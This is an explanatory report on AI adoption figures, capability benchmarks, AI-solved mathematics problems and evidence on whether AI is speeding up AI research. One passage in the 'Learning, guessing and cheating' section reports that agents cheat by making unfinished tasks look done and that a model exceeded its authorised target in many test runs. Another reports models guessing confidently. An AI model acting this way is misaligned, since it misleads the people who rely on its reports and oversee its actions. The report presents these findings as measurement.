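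The share of people who have ever sought emotional help from a chatbot is much larger than the share of messages that ask for it. In the survey behind *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 26.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT for mental health support. The survey includes someone who did this once in a month of a hundred other questions, but that person barely affects the message data.

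ChatGPT's records also don't cover apps made for companionship. The best known is Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. WIRED's *Character.AI Gave Up on AGI. Now It's Selling Stories* (2025) reported that the app had about 20 million monthly users, and the company has said they spend more than an hour a day on it on average. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, but they each sent an average of fewer than four messages a day. Companion apps therefore have a far smaller audience but may take up much more of each user's time. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. Most of those users still spent more time with real friends.

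Character.AI's founders had hoped to build AGI, and the company now presents itself as an entertainment business. This change fits Newport's account of the industry better than OpenAI's conduct does. But the founders had already left for Google, where they could work on much larger models, so the change is weak evidence about whether AGI is possible soon.

Role play appears to be much more common on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, than on ChatGPT. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covered 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens. Role play made up 52% of the tokens for open models, which anyone can download and modify, and those models handled about 30% of all tokens, according to a summary on the research site Empirical Economics of AI. Role play on open models was therefore about 16% of all OpenRouter tokens, compared with 0.4%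 of ChatGPT messages.

Much of that gap probably comes from who uses OpenRouter, since hobbyists often choose open models because they have fewer content restrictions. Some of it comes from long conversations, because a model normally processes the whole conversation again before each reply. A story written over 50 exchanges of 200 tokens each is 10,000 tokens long, but the model processes about 255,000 tokens in total.

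Programming grew much faster on the same service. Its share of tokens rose from 11% in May 2025 to around 50% in November, according to a chart in OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025).

### How much AI content people watch, read and hear

AI has made songs, articles and videos very cheap to produce, so their quantity is poor evidence that anybody wants them. The best measurements are for music, because the French streaming service Deezer has a tool that detects AI-generated tracks. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), Deezer reported in October that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams.

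Listening to AI-generated music on Deezer has grown from a very low level. In November 2025, AI tracks made up 34% of uploads and about 0.5% of streams, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. By April 2026, they made up 44% of uploads and 1–3% of streams, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). But Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, usually generated by programs set up to play the tracks and collect royalties. If 85% of these streams are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

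These numbers may understate how popular AI music would be elsewhere. Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommended playlists (Michigan Public, 2025), so listeners seldom come across them by accident. The comparison of uploads with streams is also uneven, because the uploads are one day's new tracks, while the streams include many decades of recordings. Most new songs by people get few plays too. A fairer test would compare AI and human tracks uploaded in the same week.

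Written articles show a similar but smaller gap. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) that AI wrote about half of new web articles, while its related study found that people had written 86% of the articles in Google's search results. Both estimates depend on detection software, which makes mistakes.

Short videos may be different. For *AI Slop Report* (2025), the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and classified the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it. About 21% were low-quality AI productions. Kapwing used only one account, which had no viewing history, and decided for itself what counted as low quality. Still, the result suggests that AI content can reach a large audience when a platform's algorithm recommends it, which Deezer's does not. How much AI content people consume over the next five years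 will depend partly on what platforms choose to recommend.

People also make content for themselves and their friends, which these measurements don't count. Images and other media are the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT worldwide, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), although that category includes requests to analyse pictures as well as create them.

### What personal use is worth as evidence

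A full-time employee who works 40 hours a week and sleeps eight hours a night spends about 36% of waking time at work. Work accounts for a similar share of messages on individual ChatGPT plans, 32.2%. People who used a general-purpose assistant evenly through the day would produce roughly the same split, however capable the assistant was. So a high share of personal messages is perhaps 90% likely if AI is becoming mainly a consumer medium and 60% likely if it is not, a ratio of 1.5 in favour of the consumer medium. The split is almost no evidence of what models will be able to do by 2031.

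Much personal use is also for practical help rather than entertainment. In the privacy survey, 47.0% of respondents had asked ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, 35.3% had discussed their personal finances with it and 12.7% had sought legal guidance. Without a chatbot, some of them would have paid a professional or asked a knowledgeable friend, and others would have gone without help. A parent who uses ChatGPT to explain fractions to a child is doing a tutor's work, though it doesn't appear in any record of wages or fees.

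This help may be very valuable. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that generative AI gave Americans at least $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, about 26 times OpenAI's worldwide revenue that year. The estimate comes from choice experiments like those on Facebook and has the same weaknesses. But people seem to find more uses for AI with experience. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

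An AI product could have every feature of a consumer medium, including advertisements, and still give a billion people free expert advice, which would matter more than another form of television. Usage records show that people ask for such advice, but not whether the answers are as good as a doctor's or a lawyer's.

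## What capability tests and solved research problems show

By late 2026, the best public AI models could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, and AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Yet without human help, agents inside OpenAI completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Today's systems fall short of AGI as defined here, and the size of the gap depends largely on whether a computer can check the work.

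### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of AI's ability to do long tasks is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, and the AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

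METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, with clear criteria that a program can score. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results. In its simplest form the curve is:

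chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the model has a one-half chance of success), and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a 40-hour horizon and k is 1, it should succeed at 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% success horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

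AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete measured in human working time, has grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, a researcher at METR, puts it at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report by The Information that Faisal (2026) cites in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The same article puts the horizon's doubling time at 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. From 2019 through 2025, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year on average.

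### How far to trust the numbers

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Correcting for this raised the horizons by 28–47%.

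Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had guessed the human time for many of the longest. The uncertainty range for its estimate of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new version of the task set with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

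METR also often quotes an 80% horizon, but it is not a fully separate check. METR (2026) acknowledges that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that does better on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon.

Increasing the length of tasks AI can complete by the same multiple is not always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were nearly equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This casts some doubt on the older part of the trend, but not on the recent part, because difficulty rises steadily with length beyond half an hour.

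Another complaint is that AI companies train for the kind of work these tests measure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the longer tasks in an earlier version involved cybersecurity or machine learning, which OpenAI openly targets. There were only 14 of these longer tasks, so one or two extra successes could raise the horizon considerably. The enlarged task sets reduce the small-sample problem, but companies can still train for the kinds of work tested. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

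### Claims that AGI has arrived

At Astra's launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." He later said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and said AGI had arrived. Both men's companies sell products that depend on enthusiasm for AI, and neither man defined AGI or offered a test for it.

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a historical claim that Astra might begin an era, as the first smartphone did without having every feature of later ones. That makes the claim hard to refute. Brockman called AGI more of a mission or spiritual concept and acknowledged that the AGI clause in OpenAI's old contract no longer exists. Bauschard's own verdict is "proto-AGI".

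The AGI Society, a research association that predates the current boom, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Its paper *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Some of the tests don't fit a definition limited to intellectual work well, such as the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The employment test, which measures whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid for, fits much better. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra had not been tested directly on several of the proposed dimensions.

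The available scores are uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses ordinary computer programs, and only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. A person who could solve nearly all of the mathematics problems would normally find the office work easy. Tasks that are easier for people are not necessarily easier for AI, so a high score on a hard subject is poor evidence of ability in an easier one.

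Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who promoted the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His first point is a weak criticism, because a system that could do whatever a skilled researcher can do, in every field, would meet the definition of AGI used here. But Goertzel was describing only the work he had given Astra, which was the work of one researcher and not of every field.

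### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, did the most to encourage talk of AGI. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal in few moves. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This report defines AGI by the ability to do work rather than the ability to learn.

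People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but in spring 2026 AI could solve almost none. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two then-leading models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves.

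The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries over only the model's own notes from one request to the next, so any reasoning the model didn't write down is lost. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories to fit within the model's input limit.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
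| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes the bottom row. With no extra reasoning, Astra on the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort on the standard harness. The article also rightly criticizes a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

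But the headline is overstated. The adapter lets the model remember its own reasoning, as the human players could, and contains no hints about the games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of the same kind of memory on Sol. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, so most of the increase from there to 99.9% must come from the model. The adapter score is better for comparing Astra with people, though the standard score is better for comparing companies.

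About 500 members of the public had played the games, and Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real situations lack.

### Problems that AI has solved

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

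In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to "true" or "false" so that every condition in a list of short conditions holds. Computer scientists believed that the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI published an algorithm whose solving time grows slower than exponentially, with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, and reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that a Claude model found the main idea without human input.

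The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, describes how prime numbers are distributed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks and released a proof on 20 November. The proof was about 17 million lines for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and at first there was no paper for people to read. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof was correct and that it proved the right statement. A group led by Luke Sernau has since cut it to about 76,000 lines.

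Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different, which had been an open question since 1979. In September, an internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society uses this case to warn against crediting one system with the work of several. The distinction matters for judging whether Astra is AGI, but much less for predicting what AI companies will be able to build by 2031.

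People still contributed a good deal to much of this work. According to VentureBeat, they set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. When Astra helped define part of the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid, the physicist Nathaniel Craig provided the strategy and Astra led the detailed proof. The Claude algorithm for 3-SAT shows that the main idea need not come from a person. Choosing which problems are worth solving is a different skill, and mathematicians had already made that choice over decades for every result above.

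### Why checkable problems suit AI

Training by trial and error works well when a program can check the answer, as with a proof or code that has good tests, but less well when nobody will know for a year whether the answer was good, as with a choice of research direction.

Being able to check answers also helps after training. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt. In 500 independent attempts, it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^500), and a proof checker can immediately identify a correct proof. If the model instead has a 1% chance of writing an excellent strategy for a hospital, 500 attempts should produce about five. But somebody would have to find them among about 495 worse ones without trying them all, since the hospital can follow only one.

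Five days after the Riemann proof, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, released a quantum theory of gravity developed with Astra. Lean could not be used to test whether the theory describes the world, and physicists are still disputing it.

METR's November update shows the same divide. One new task asked models to design tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" the bar at designing tests, whereas a year ago it rated the best models "clearly below the bar". But these ratings depend on judgement, so nobody can extrapolate them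 as they can a time horizon.

### Tests on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. The last column below applies METR's curve to a model with a 40-hour horizon, again with k equal to 1.

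| Time a person would need | Done unaided, March 2026 | Done unaided, October 2026 | Implied by a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | about 93% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | about 87% |

The March figures imply a horizon of a little under one hour on real tasks. The October figures imply about three hours, which is less than a tenth of METR's. By this rough calculation, the horizon on real tasks more than tripled in seven months, doubling about every four months. Performance on real tasks therefore seems to be improving almost as fast as performance on METR's test, though from a much lower level.

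Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same source. At an 80% success rate, he estimates a horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and about nine minutes on Google's. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predict.

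Naam is right that people should not read METR's horizons as the length of job an agent can take over. His growth figures are less convincing, because an 80% threshold is very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to skill. If 15% of real requests are impossible as stated, or need a decision that only the employee can make, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80%. Naam considers this objection. Such tasks affect the 50% figures less, but those figures cover only a few months at one company, whose staff may have started giving agents harder work.

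Success also varies with the kind of task, even within a single profession in software, the field where AI is strongest. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Two tests covered a wider range of occupations. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief. Experienced professionals compared the results with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 won or tied in 71%. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, tested AI agents on whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture and animation. The best agent produced acceptable work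 on only 2.5% of them.

These results differ mostly because the tests required different work. GDPval supplied the background and required one document, while a freelance project might need many files that fit together and a client's approval. Both sets of figures cover models that predate Astra, so they are a better guide to which work is harder for AI than to how much of it AI can now do.

### Learning, guessing and cheating

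A new employee learns over months how a firm works, but a model's internal settings normally stay fixed after release, so it has to rely on written notes and whatever fits into one session. METR therefore compares its results with the work of a new hire or a freelancer, since people who know a project well would finish most of the tasks faster. Astra's games show that a model can learn a great deal within a session, and the effect of the adapter suggests that better memory software could partly make up for the lack of longer-term learning. Nobody has yet shown that an AI can keep improving at a particular job for a year, as a good employee does.

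Models also guess at questions they can't answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this as a share of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If each model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, Astra would give about 18 wrong answers and Argon about one. Because the rates differ so much between companies, frequent guessing seems to result from how companies train their models and not from a fixed limit of the technology.

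Some agents also cheat, for example by making a task look finished when it isn't. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran agents through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Two weaker performers, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in more than half. OpenAI had earlier found that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs on a difficult or impossible task, while the first version of Astra never did. Astra cheats least among the leading models but also guesses most, so a single "reliability" figure would not describe it.

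These failings matter more when nobody checks the output. A commenter on Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* says that 50% success is very useful to a researcher who reviews every result and keeps the good ones, but would be a disaster in a service whose output goes straight to customers. The commenter says such a service needs 95% to 99.9%, depending on the field. On the illustrative curve above, a model with a 40-hour horizon reaches 99% only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

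### Do benchmarks measure jobs?

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) argues that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace, although executives and campaigners use it as if it did. METR agrees. Its tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

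The usual reply is that AI systems keep passing tests once thought out of reach. In January, Cotra guessed that AI's longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too low. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% on the same harness within months.

The reply is good evidence of how fast AI is improving, but weak evidence of how much remains to be done. Researchers can build tests only from tasks they can describe and score, and AI companies can train for the same tasks. AI may therefore pass many tests without getting better at work that nobody knows how to score. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's attempt to measure some of this work. The objection is strongest as a warning about what AI can do now. OpenAI's researchers did not design their daily work as a benchmark, yet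 agents' success on the shorter tasks still doubled between March and October.

### What a consumer medium would not have led one to expect

People who expected AI to become a new medium would have anticipated better chat, pictures and video, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, should have surprised them. Week-long programming tasks should have too, because their view implies that progress on long independent work would stall. These results do not conflict with the view's predictions about use and revenue, since a company whose AI can do such work can still earn money from advertisements.

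The evidence separates AGI less sharply from the normal technology view than from the consumer-medium expectation. Suppose, with invented figures, that progress this fast by late 2026 was 50% likely if AGI arrives by 2031, 20% likely if the normal technology view is right and 10% likely on the consumer-medium expectation. The progress then favours AGI by 2.5 to 1 over the normal technology view and by 5 to 1 over the consumer medium. The large gap between tests and real work is evidence against AGI by 2031. If that gap was 60% likely with AGI by 2031 and 85% likely under either of the other two views, it multiplies the odds on AGI by about 0.7. Someone choosing only between AGI and the normal technology view, who began at 25% on AGI, would move to about 37% after both updates.

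## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Google DeepMind had reported a few weeks earlier that AI was not significantly speeding up its own research as a whole. The disagreement matters most to people who expect AGI soon, because many of them assume AI will help build better AI. A forecaster who extends the recent trend assumes research will continue at roughly its old pace. If AI raises that pace, AGI could arrive well before the trend implies.

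### The loop and its slowest step

AI that helps build AI even better at building AI is usually called recursive self-improvement. If a company takes 12 months to develop one generation of models, and each generation cuts the time needed to develop the next by 20%, ten generations take about 54 months instead of 120. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each generation may need more work than the last. If it needs 25% more, the two effects cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and each generation still takes 12 months. AI can therefore do a great deal of research without causing runaway progress.

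AI researchers repeat four steps: they choose an experiment, write the code for it, run it on many chips, and judge what the result means for the next experiment. The table shows a hypothetical project that takes 100 hours without AI.

| Step | Without AI | AI makes coding ten times faster | AI makes everything except running ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the experiment | 10 hours | 10 hours | 1 hour |
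| Writing code | 50 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Running the experiment | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Judging the result | 20 hours | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 55 hours | 28 hours |
| Overall speed-up | none | 1.8 times | 3.6 times |

In the last column, 80% of the work is ten times faster, but the project is only 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would take 20 hours, a fivefold speed-up.

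Choosing experiments better can raise this limit. If researchers chose well enough to need half as much computing, running the experiments would take ten hours, the total would fall to 18 hours and the speed-up would reach 5.6. People in the field call this skill "research taste", and whether AI has it matters more than how fast AI can write.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The estimate of a twofold speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made it. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic, who interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic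 gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them.

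The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed the assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

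Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Brinsa adds that a relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the model called Mythos, with no other change in pace. METR was able to add models that only Anthropic's staff had used, dating them from the day most employees got access. A single jump fits the expanded data less well.

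Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. METR lists which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and says much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question, how much of the acceleration AI caused.

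METR's guess is about 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR still thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

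New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. On Epoch AI's public index, the best scores rose by 14 points a year after the first such models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A company that went from 6 to 14 points a year that month would have averaged about 11.5 over METR's baseline period, so staying at 14 afterward would look like a 1.2-fold acceleration. Reasoning models could therefore account for a small part of METR's estimate, but not for a doubling.

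### From a doubling to a 1.7-fold speed-up

The AI Futures Project used METR's figures to estimate how much AI alone has sped up progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it at 1.7 times. That figure fits a calculation in which the causes multiply and AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

speed-up due to AI = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The other causes then contribute a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and 1.74 × 1.15 is 2. The same formula puts AI's contribution at about 1.2 if the overall speed-up is 1.3, and about 2.4 if it is 3. If AI caused only half of a doubling, its contribution would be 1.4. The 1.7 is therefore no more certain than METR's guess of 80% and its estimate of the overall pace.

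It also surprised the people who calculated it. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the group's most aggressive forecast. Lifland and colleagues responded by moving their dates for automated research much earlier. But the measurement is so noisy that the surprise is also a reason to suspect the true value is closer to what people expected. An AI contribution of 1.2 or 1.3, which is within METR's range, would still be a real acceleration.

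### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of AI progress would require speeding up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why:

1. Models improve because companies use more compute to train them and because researchers find better methods. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods had contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, since AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.
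2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives them equal weight, progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). With no extra compute, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

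Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal polls on the company's messaging system, where they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji reactions. The agreement with Cotra's figure is also less impressive than it looks, because her figure depends heavily on the weights given to compute and labour. If compute has twice the weight of labour, the second step gives 8 to 27 instead of 4 to 9. If labour has twice the weight of compute, it gives about 3 to 5.

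People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The same month, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and thought the results gave little evidence about the overall risk.

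Output counts have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Even a tenfold increase in coding speed made the invented project less than twice as fast overall.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning acceleration across the whole process. Google also found that AI was automating some parts of the process while people remained involved.

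People's continued involvement is weak evidence against a speed-up. An engineer who used to write five changes a week and now guides AI through 40 produces eight times as many, even though a person is involved in every one. The finding about the whole process is better evidence because it includes the steps that AI has not made faster.

By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was telling the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own. A few days earlier, Kavukcuoglu had said on the lab's podcast that agents now control part of its compute and use it to run experiments for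 the next Gemini model. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that the lab has not disclosed the size of that share and that Kavukcuoglu thinks full self-improvement is still far away.

Both accounts could be true. AI might help with every step while the total effect is too small to count as significant, or the lab's practice might have changed within weeks. Google's four Gemini 4 releases between 13 October and 18 November do not show whether research has sped up, because they were versions of one generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release more versions without improving its best model any faster. The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on a defined question about the whole research process, while calling something a major factor does not specify the size of the speed-up.

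Google's finding does not refute METR's either, because Anthropic may make better use of AI in research. But if AI had doubled the pace of research at one leading laboratory, a similar company with similarly strong models should have noticed at least a smaller effect.

### Can AI choose and judge research?

AI is still worse than experienced researchers at judging research proposals that nobody has tried. *TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher.

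With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the best model may have done little better than guessing.

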